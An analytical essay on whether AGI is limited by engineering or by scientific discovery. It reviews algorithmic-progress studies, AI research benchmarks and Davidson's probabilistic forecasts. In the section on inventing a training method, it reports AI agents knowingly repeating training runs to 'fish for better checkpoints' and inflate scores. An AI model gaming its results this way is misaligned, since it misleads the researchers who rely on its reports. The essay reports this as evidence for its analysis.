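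Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company always uses a design twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, and only its budget grows. Its methods appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Forecasters who expect algorithms to keep getting about three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner did, therefore need evidence from recent comparisons. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is small inside AI companies, because they probably compare their methods with those of a few months earlier.

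Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied the training data that Gundlach's team had left out. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models with different combinations of the two. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, so a newer recipe helped even with older data.

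Most of the data work was engineering. In 2019 the text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 developers were collecting text from the whole internet and training a separate program to pick out the documents that would help a model most. But Patel and Han started in 2019, when the transformer was already in use, so they could not detect the largest change Gundlach's team found. Their models were also small, and careful selection probably matters less for large models, which have room for mediocre text. They judged the models on ten fairly easy tests, and they point out that many design improvements made it possible to train very large models, a benefit their measure leaves out.

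Recent models from Anthropic also suggest that methods matter a great deal. Faisal reports that Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If both figures are right, these models took less than five times as much computing power to train as GPT-4, yet they are far more capable. Better methods and data must explain much of the difference. Anthropic's figure may not include the computing power it spent on experiments while developing those methods, so scale may have contributed more than this comparison suggests.

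### The transformer

Before 2017, most of the best language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM. They process a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary that can lose details. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in 2017. It uses a mechanism called attention to compare words directly, however far apart they are. It can also process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

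The transformer looks like an engineering refinement if we consider what went into it. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent translation systems, and "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) removed the recurrent part. It kept the established training method, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Its immediate aim was better machine translation.

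The transformer looks more like a discovery if we ask what people could have predicted. The team had no theory for predicting how well the design would work at a much larger scale. A forecaster in 2016 with a perfect scaling law for LSTMs could have predicted the loss of larger LSTMs, but not the arrival of a design that improved faster as it grew.

The transformer seems to have saved a great deal of time and money, but greater scale might eventually have made up for its absence. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training budgets for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, budgets would grow 352-fold in about four years, so without the transformer, progress might have been about four years behind by 2023. This rough figure is probably too low, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale and LSTMs make poorer use of parallel chips. It also assumes that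 investors would have kept paying for larger LSTMs despite weaker results.

For several years after the transformer was introduced, much of AI's gains came from scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training, and says that new abilities came "not through scientific breakthroughs" but through repeating roughly the same process at larger scales.

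### Training models to reason

OpenAI's o1 learned to reason at length by attempting problems with checkable answers. In this kind of training, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the successful reasoning more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method and reported that its model had learned to write longer solutions and recheck its work without being shown how.

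Reinforcement learning was decades old by 2024, and researchers had known since 2022 that models do better on mathematics when asked to reason step by step. Aschenbrenner had expected laboratories to make models think before answering. DeepSeek's quick success also suggests that a competent team could develop the method, though o1 had already shown that it could work, which made the search easier.

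The results were larger than an ordinary refinement would produce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models. But it also warns that several changes came within a few months of one another. Companies did more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and users let them use more computing power on each answer. Progress did not accelerate on one of the four measures Epoch AI examined, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

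The speed-up also came to different companies at different times. A later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, as one would expect if reasoning training gave each a single boost when it adopted the method on a large scale. Other people attribute Anthropic's later speed-up to help from AI systems that write code, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

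Reasoning training has its own measured trend, but further improvement may require far more computing power. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed scores on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rising in a roughly straight line with each tenfold increase in computing power. When the model used 100 times as much computing power to answer questions, its score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. *How Well Does RL Scale?* notes that the line for additional training was only half as steep. If it stayed straight, the same improvement would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. But OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, and the charts cover only one early model.

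Whether these two advances were discoveries depends on what it means to know the principles beforehand:

| What "known principles" means | The transformer | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that networks can learn when an algorithm adjusts their weights | Refinement | Refinement |
| Having a measured trend that predicts the result | Discovery, because the trend for LSTMs did not predict it | Discovery, because pre-training loss did not predict it |
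| Having a theory that allows calculation before building | Found by trial, and still only partly explained | Found by trial, and still only partly explained |

The first meaning is so broad that almost any future advance in neural networks would count as a refinement, so someone using it could call AGI an engineering problem whatever happened. The third has the opposite fault, because people could cite any improvement that lacked a full theory as proof that AGI needs science. The second is the most useful for forecasting, since anyone can check whether a trend published in advance predicted a later result. By that test, both advances were discoveries, but laboratories made them quickly, from familiar parts and while working on practical problems.

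### Results that would count against each side

The RAND review calls this disagreement the "capability crux" and treats it as arguably the central dispute in forecasting AGI. It divides the dispute into two questions: whether scaling will keep improving models, and whether the resulting abilities will amount to general intelligence. "Scaling maximalists" answer yes to both and expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning is a sound foundation but needs significant further work, and their estimates range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.

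The review's two labels fit the recent evidence awkwardly, though it leaves room for mixed views. It describes maximalists as regarding better algorithms as incidental compared with more computing power. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 and the progress Claude models made on modest training budgets were not incidental, but neither required abandoning the transformer or pre-training. Maximalists and their opponents could therefore disagree about whether reasoning training is an incremental improvement or a new paradigm.

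According to the review, the most informative evidence will come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train. Both sides expect scores on existing tests to rise, so the review's criterion is whether these models can also handle new kinds of problems, reason about cause and effect, and complete long, multi-step tasks.

The engineering view would be weaker if companies ran training on that scale, loss and reinforcement-learning scores improved as the trends predicted, and the models still failed to learn continuously or handle unfamiliar situations. One disappointing model would not be enough, because a company can train a model badly. OpenAI's loss barely moved for about three years before it began to fall quickly. Several companies would have to fail in the same way. It would also count against the view if one of them then succeeded with a method no earlier trend had predicted.

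The science view would be less plausible if models acquired those abilities through existing methods, with more computing power, better data and more training tasks. Its supporters would need to say in advance which abilities they think present methods can't produce. Otherwise they could respond to each success by naming another gap, just as supporters of the engineering view could call every new method a refinement.

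A direct test would be to run a complete training recipe from 2024, including its reinforcement learning, with the computing power of 2026 and compare the result with a current model trained on the same budget. If the old recipe came close, scale would explain most of the progress since 2024. If it fell far behind, researchers could add the newer methods one at a time to see whether a few large ideas or many small ones made the difference. Gundlach's team has done experiments of this kind with small models, as have Patel and Han, but the leading companies would have to provide the recipes and pay for the largest runs.

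## Whether AI systems can do the missing research themselves

A science-limited goal is hard to schedule because nobody knows when someone will have the missing idea. People usually make this argument with human researchers in mind. If AI systems could do the research, a company could run as many of them as it had chips for, and the discoveries AGI needs might come at a pace set by computing power. AGI would still be science-limited by definition, but money could speed it up much as it speeds up an engineering project.

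Anthropic has described an extreme version, in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace, as The Decoder reports. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, explain how such a process could outrun even exponential growth. They estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend 2.5 times as many dollars on it, and better algorithms make it go three times as far. Multiplied together, these factors give growth of about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. In exponential growth that rate stays the same. But if AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement also speeds up the next. A simple model of this is

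dA/dt = cA²,

where A is the AI's ability and c is a constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first took a year, the next would take six months and the one after that three, and A would become infinite after two years. Nothing real grows like this for long. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow the process well before then, but say that nobody knows at what point.

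Their report is mainly about what happens after AGI, when AI can by definition do research as well as people. It treats new paradigms and self-improvement as two routes to still more capable systems, which AI developers could follow at the same time. Applying the argument to AGI itself requires AI that can make discoveries before it has every human ability. This is logically possible, since a system that cannot cook might still invent a better way to train models. But the system would need whatever abilities research requires, and present models may lack some of those.

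### Proofs that a computer can check

AI's most impressive discoveries so far are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. Armstrong and Sotala had used this conjecture as their example of a discovery whose timing nobody could predict. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The day after its release, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines.

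On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs, both checked in Lean, of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, and implies that some easily defined polynomials would take far too many additions and multiplications to calculate. VentureBeat reports that Claude wrote Anthropic's paper.

These results weaken David Deutsch's argument that machines cannot create new explanations, although people had chosen both problems long before. Alpöge and Claude both worked on the Riemann proof, so it does not show what Claude could have done alone.

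Mathematics may nevertheless be a poor guide to AI research. Lean can check a model's reasoning with little computation and no human help, and a proof that passes is finished. A model can therefore make many attempts and keep the few that work. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, comparing the result with that of a good existing method, and repeating the comparison to rule out luck. Even then, the method may fail in a larger model. Mathematicians also knew exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to establish, whereas nobody can specify what the missing idea for AGI must do.

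In the same month, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat reports that the proposal remains contested. Lean could at most check the derivations, because only observation can show whether nature behaves as the theory predicts.

### Choosing experiments

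When experiments are expensive, researchers need to choose them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from the ability to write code. A model describes an experiment, a coding agent carries it out and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. The coding agent is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each run gets up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and kept them private so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

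Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits as Claude Opus 5.5, but they could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Claude was therefore compared with the best of a few people on each task, not the best of all 24.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time a model and an expert needed to reach the same score. The model's multiplier is the expert's chip time divided by the model's. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, though it refused to do one of the eight tasks. At that rate, it would match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours. Its runs cost $282 each on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay.

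The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores, which don't account for chip time, have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, without accelerating. Models have become much quicker at reaching good results, but their best results have not improved nearly as fast.

The tasks also had a quick and reliable score, so they resembled proofs more than most AI research does. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall was not statistically significant. The experts had not tried this harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would have compared with them on it.

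Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI solutions by how new they were and did the same for the experts' solutions.

| Class | Meaning | Share of experts' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | A standard recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings | 20% |
| Composed | A new combination of published components | 72% |
| Modified | At least one published component with its structure changed | 8% |
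| Invented | At least one component that is new to the literature | 0% |

None of the AI solutions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts invented nothing either, so this is not strong evidence that models cannot make discoveries. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, or the tasks may not have called for it. An important discovery might also be labelled as something less than invented. Even the transformer might count only as modified, since its designers built it from familiar parts.

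Combining known ideas can produce something quite clever. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built the 48 tasks in *FrontierCS 2* from published computer science papers and their code. For nearly every task, they deleted the code that contained a paper's main contribution and gave an AI agent five hours to write something better. To pass, the agent had to match or beat thresholds based on the original on every measure, including tests it had not seen. Opus 5.5 passed 58 per cent of the time, but there were 16 tasks that none of the twelve agents passed.

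One of these tasks concerned private lookups, in which someone reads a database entry without the server learning which one. In the original system, every reply included a check value for each group of entries, because requesting only the value needed would have revealed the previous lookup. A model called Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all these values with two checksums, using a method that disk arrays use to recover data when two disks fail. No other successful agent shortened the replies nearly as much. But Mang and colleagues had told the agents which part of the system to replace, and the code still contained the names of the deleted functions, help that a researcher looking for the missing idea behind AGI would not have.

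### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder problem set by Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers chose a recent invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. The researchers gave each model a strong existing method and asked it to invent a better one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to analysing the results.

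Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that broke the task's limits, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. In their transcripts, both recognised that they were doing this, and Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People had to check this work by hand, whereas Lean would have rejected a false proof. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed a related weakness in Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to find out whether a small gain was real. The best human experts measured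 the random variation at the start.

The comparison was harsh on the AI systems in one respect. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had worked, and did not give the same problem to human researchers, many of whom would presumably have failed too. The comparison also covered only one invention, which is a very small sample.

But newer models did not fully solve the problem even when they knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had both apparently learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up, although the method was known to work. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still fell short of the original result. An agent also had to persist with the right idea and make it work.

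Other researchers have found that AI systems rarely invent new methods, even in longer or less restricted work. In *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), seven models attempted 36 tasks three times each, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The models were good at writing programs that ran correctly, but AI judges considered only three of their 252 best solutions to be new approaches. Li and colleagues call such agents "engineering optimizers". Prime Intellect, an AI company, suspected that its agents had struggled to find new ideas because they focused too much on existing work. It removed their internet access, but the agents still produced no fundamentally new method.

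### Questions without a score

Much research has no score to improve, so a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can do this kind of research, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers then graded the papers Claude wrote as they would grade conference submissions.

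One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has been given data unlike what it was built for. For each, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running its own model, further credit for experiments, and internet access. The organisers fixed a software fault, extended the original deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no guidance on the research.

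The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. The original authors found that the agents' first ideas were much like their own, but rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

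The agents had dropped good ideas too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

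Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. However, both models are now several months old.

These failures could create a circular problem. Learning from a week of disappointing results and changing the plan seems to draw on continual learning and long-term planning, two of the abilities Hassabis thinks AI still lacks. If AI needs those abilities to do open-ended research, researchers can't rely on it to discover how to acquire them. People might have to make those discoveries first, perhaps with AI doing most of the engineering.

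### What the companies report

Companies report much more AI-led research than these tests might suggest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research and development AI performs. It estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's models. The company plans to have outside evaluators work inside it to monitor such figures.

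This is very rapid growth, but AI's share of the work may differ from its share of the discoveries. Project Hindsight's count of events had a similar weakness. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, a more modest claim than saying it could produce those shifts.

The effect on speed also depends on the work that remains. Suppose the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly while the rest took as long as before. The work would then take 74 per cent of the original time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead.

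OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical account of the release does not mention this. Outsiders can rarely check such claims. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that public information on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. It also warns that existing evidence is not enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop.

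### Whether more chips would bring discoveries

Agents that rarely have good ideas could still make discoveries if companies ran enough of them and could recognise a success. The pace would then depend largely on the cost of checking each attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a thousand finds an important new method. If each attempt costs $282, like Opus 5.5's runs in TasteVal, a discovery costs $282,000 on average. An attempt that uses 3,000 hours of chip time, as Epoch AI allowed, costs $7,500 at TasteVal's price of $2.50 an hour, so a discovery costs $7.5 million. If each idea needs a $10 million training run to test it, a discovery costs $10 billion.

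Better judgement could reduce the number of experiments needed. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and earlier results. They compared the models' average error with the error from guessing that each score will match the previous one, and with the minimum error that random variation allows. The models have closed about half the gap between the two, and on the present trend they would close 90 per cent of it by October 2030. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, although the confidence interval included no gain, and it cost 53 per cent more.

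Small experiments can also mislead. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with model size, so an agent with one chip would have seen only a small part of that advantage and might reasonably have spent its remaining hours on something else.

How much this matters depends on the kind of idea AGI needs. Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If AGI requires more incremental changes, agents that tune and combine known methods may be able to supply them, and a company could get more of them by buying more chips. But Gundlach's team credited the transformer alone with most of the gain they could explain. If AGI depends on another idea that important, many small improvements may not replace it, and no agent has yet produced such an idea in these tests.

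Extra chips can't fully replace time either. They let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but researchers use the results of one round to plan the next, and some rounds, such as tests of continual learning, could take months.

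## What each classification implies for how long AGI takes

People should draw different conclusions from a year without AGI depending on whether it is engineering-limited or science-limited. Engineers working through a list of known tasks usually have fewer left after a year, so success becomes more likely the next year, while scientists searching for an unknown principle may gain only some evidence that it is hard to find.

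The hazard rate is the chance that people reach a goal in the next year, given that they have not reached it yet. Survival is the chance that they still have not reached it after a given time. If the hazard rate is 10 per cent in each of three years, survival after three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent.

### Known tasks and unknown rates

Suppose an engineering project consists of three consecutive tasks, each equally likely to take one year or two. The project takes three years with probability 1/8, four with probability 3/8, five with probability 3/8 and six with probability 1/8. The hazard rate is zero for the first two years, 12.5 per cent in the third, 43 per cent in the fourth, 75 per cent in the fifth and 100 per cent in the sixth. Real projects are less predictable because the list of tasks is never complete, but the hazard rate still rises as long as the work goes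 roughly to plan.

Suppose a discovery has the same chance of success every year, but nobody knows whether that chance is 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and the two seem equally likely. The best estimate for the first year is the average, 5.5 per cent. Ten years of failure would have a 35 per cent chance of happening at the higher rate and a 90 per cent chance at the lower. After ten such years, the probability that the higher rate is correct therefore falls from 50 per cent to 28 per cent, and the estimate for the next year falls to 3.5 per cent. After twenty years of failure, the estimate is 2.2 per cent.

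The discovery itself has not become any harder. Ord (2023) illustrates this in *The Lindy Effect* with a radioactive atom of unknown half-life. The atom's physical properties never change, but the longer it lasts, the more reason an observer has to think it belongs to a long-lived kind. Ord also shows that if the observer is sure the true rate is above some minimum, the estimated rate levels off at that minimum, as it would at 1 per cent in the example. The estimate keeps falling towards zero only if the observer can't rule out rates arbitrarily close to zero.

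### Davidson's forecast

In March 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this kind of reasoning to forecast AGI in the broad sense, with the added condition that it cost no more than a human doing the same work. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), he asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, and had heard only how much effort went into the research each year and that AGI had not arrived. He deliberately left out what AI systems could do.

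Davidson started from a rule Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814, that after n failures in a row, the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as one attempt gives 64 failures, so the chance of AGI is 1 in 66 for the next year and 20 per cent by 2036. He rejected this result because the same rule gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 per cent in the first ten. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long one attempt lasts. If it lasts two years, the 91 per cent becomes 83 per cent.

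He replaced the 50 per cent with a first-trial probability of 1/X, where X is a number the forecaster chooses. A second setting, the number of "virtual successes", controls how strongly failures count, and he mostly set it to one. The chance of success in the next year, after n failed years, is then

1 / (X + n),

and the chance of no success in the first n years is

(X − 1) / (X − 1 + n).

The second formula follows from the first. The chance of failing in year one is (X − 1)/X, in year two X/(X + 1), in year three (X + 1)/(X + 2), and so on. In the product of these fractions, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The formula also makes X easy to interpret, because the chance of success reaches one half after X − 1 years.

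To choose X, Davidson looked for earlier goals that AGI resembles. He listed eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. The list included only successes, and he tried to allow for that. Counting inventions that transformed work and society suggested a yearly chance below 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year, but he thought this comparison was the least relevant. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300, and said that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. These comparisons are the least certain part of the framework, and Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) calls them the most important part.

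With X = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 came to about 4 per cent. Davidson then tried other definitions of an attempt. If each 1 per cent increase in total research counts as one attempt, the field's fast growth raises the figure to 8 per cent. If each 1 per cent increase in the computing power of the largest training run counts instead, the figure is 15 per cent. After weighing these versions and allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8 per cent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent.

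Davidson noted that the 8 per cent would fall to 4.6 per cent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. That condition has been met, unless one accepts the claims that AGI already exists. But an observer in isolation would also not know about GPT-4 and the reasoning models that followed it. The forecast is now more useful for showing how the arithmetic works than for estimating when AGI will arrive.

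### When the clock starts

Davidson's formula counts failed years from a date called the clock start. He defined it as a time before which failure reveals very little about the chance of success afterward. He usually used 1956, but he also tried 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he thought a brain has.

After m failed years, the chance of no success in the next n years is

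(X − 1 + m) / (X − 1 + m + n).

Two cases show how much the inputs matter. Both use illustrative inputs and assume that nobody has reached AGI by the end of 2026. The first uses Davidson's central figure, X = 300, and his 1956 start. After seventy years without success, the chance of no success in the next ten years is 369/379, which leaves a 2.6 per cent chance of AGI. The second assumes that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, began a new period in which AGI had a 1 in 10 chance of arriving in the first year. If the clock starts at the end of 2020, only six years have passed without success. The chance of no success in the next ten years is then 15/25, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of AGI.

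These cases differ in both inputs, and swapping one at a time shows which matters more:

| Chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 | Clock starts in 1956 | Clock starts at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 300 | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| X = 10 | 11% | 40% |

The start date hardly matters to someone who thought AGI very hard from the beginning, because adding 70 failed years to a starting figure of 299 changes the total little. It matters a lot to an optimist whose starting figure is 9, because 70 is much larger than 9. Davidson's results follow the same pattern. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9 to 12 per cent with X = 100, but left it at 1.5 per cent with X = 1000.

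When a goal changes from science-limited to engineering-limited, forecasters have good reason to count the years of failed attempts only from that change. Leo Szilard's five years of searching for a chain reaction were no evidence about how long the bomb would take once physicists had discovered fission. If the transformer or the scaling laws made AGI engineering-limited, as the discovery of fission made the bomb, the years before them should not count either. But a forecaster who restarts the count with every promising method will never learn from failure. Davidson divided his confidence between an early and a late start date. He put 15 per cent on the late start in his central estimate and 80 per cent in his highest.

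A very early start date lowers the chance of AGI much less if each year is weighted by its technological progress. One could argue that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting one attempt a year from then brings the chance by 2036 down to about 0.2 per cent. Davidson replied that technology advanced far more slowly in the past. With his weighting, everything before 1956 amounted to only 139 modern years, and with X = 100 the chance was 5 per cent.

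### Whether Davidson counts failure twice

A reader raised the most serious objection in the online discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's summary of his work. Davidson gave AGI a low first-trial probability because it is a "highly ambitious" goal, then lowered it further for every failed year. The reader argued that people know AGI is highly ambitious only because 65 years of research have not produced it, so the same failure would count twice. The reader also pointed out that the researchers who founded the field in 1956 had been very optimistic.

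Davidson answered that the description would have been fair in 1956, because a machine able to do almost all human work was obviously an ambitious aim. He had also found it hard to identify any group of comparable goals that would support a first-trial probability above 1/50. He accepted that the founders' optimism gave some reason for a higher figure, and conceded that knowing about the later failure might have made his range too cautious.

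If an unbiased person in 1956 would have chosen X = 100 instead of 300, the formula gives a 5.6 per cent chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026, instead of 2.6 per cent. So choosing 300, if that was an error, roughly halves the estimate. That is a serious flaw in a forecast, but much smaller than the gap between 2.6 and 40 per cent.

### Several steps in sequence

Davidson's basic formula gives the highest chance of success in the first year, although nobody could have built AGI in 1957. He therefore tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps one after another, each of unknown difficulty. In this model, the yearly chance of success starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. If a ten-step model and the one-step model have the same chance of success in the first hundred years, the ten-step model's yearly chance overtakes the one-step model's after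 about fifty years.

After those fifty years, the two models agree to within a factor of about two, even though ten steps sound much harder than one. This is because the isolated observer does not know how many steps researchers have already completed, and there may be only one left.

The chance of finishing by a given date is much lower if the observer knows that several steps remain. Davidson calculated it for steps that researchers can pursue at the same time, using Laplace's generous 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and assuming 64 failed years for each step. The chance of finishing by 2036 is 20 per cent with one step left, 4 per cent with two and 0.8 per cent with three. By 2120, the chances are 61, 37 and 22 per cent.

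These figures assume that the steps are independent, meaning that solving one doesn't change the odds of solving the others. That is a strong assumption for AGI, since one idea might supply several of the abilities on Demis Hassabis's list. If so, multiplying the probabilities as if each ability needed a separate discovery would greatly underestimate the chance of success.

### Mixing the two classes

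Few people are certain which class AGI belongs to. A forecaster can give each class its own formula, assign odds to the two classes, and adjust the odds as years pass. The numbers below are again illustrative, and time is counted from when the forecaster sets the odds.

For the engineering class, let the time to AGI follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 years and a sigma, or spread, of 0.5. In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so a project is as likely to take more than double its median as less than half. This spread gives about a two-thirds chance that the work takes between 3.6 and 9.9 years. Survival after t years is

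1 − Φ(ln(t/6) / 0.5),

where Φ is the standard function for the area under a bell curve. The yearly hazard rate is close to zero at first, reaches 22 per cent in the sixth year and levels off at about 27 per cent in the eleventh. It then slowly declines, which is reasonable, because a project that is very late probably had a bad plan.

For the science class, let survival be

50 / (50 + t).

This comes from averaging over many possible discovery rates, as in the example of 10 and 1 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive the same form for continuous time. If people have searched for T years without success, the chance that they fail for another t years is T/(T + t). Choosing 50 therefore amounts to assuming that people have already searched for fifty years without success, and it gives a median wait of another fifty. Sevilla and Erdil warn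 that the rule is too optimistic when a search has only just begun and there is good reason to expect it to be long.

The formula also has a very long tail, giving a 1 in 20 chance that the wait exceeds 950 years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises a similar rule for its long tail. In 1993 the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, and the rule gave it a 1 in 20 chance of lasting more than another 2,337 years. Such predictions "posit a great deal of faith in the durability of human institutions". For AGI, the tail has little effect on the forecast for the next twenty years, but it makes the average wait infinite, so only the median is meaningful.

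Suppose the forecaster starts with even odds. The chance of AGI within five years is 36 per cent in the engineering class and 9 per cent in the science class, and the average is 22 per cent. Now suppose ten years pass without AGI. Survival for ten years had a probability of 15.3 per cent in the engineering class and 83.3 per cent in the science class. The probability that AGI is science-limited is therefore

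83.3 / (83.3 + 15.3) = 84 per cent.

The chance of AGI in the following five years is now 78 per cent if AGI is engineering-limited and 8 per cent if it is science-limited. The average, weighted by the new odds of each classification, is 19 per cent.

| Years without AGI | Probability that AGI is science-limited | Chance in the next five years, if engineering | Chance in the next five years, if science | Combined chance |
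|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36% | 9% | 22% |
| 5 | 59% | 76% | 8% | 36% |
| 10 | 84% | 78% | 8% | 19% |
| 15 | 96% | 76% | 7% | 10% |

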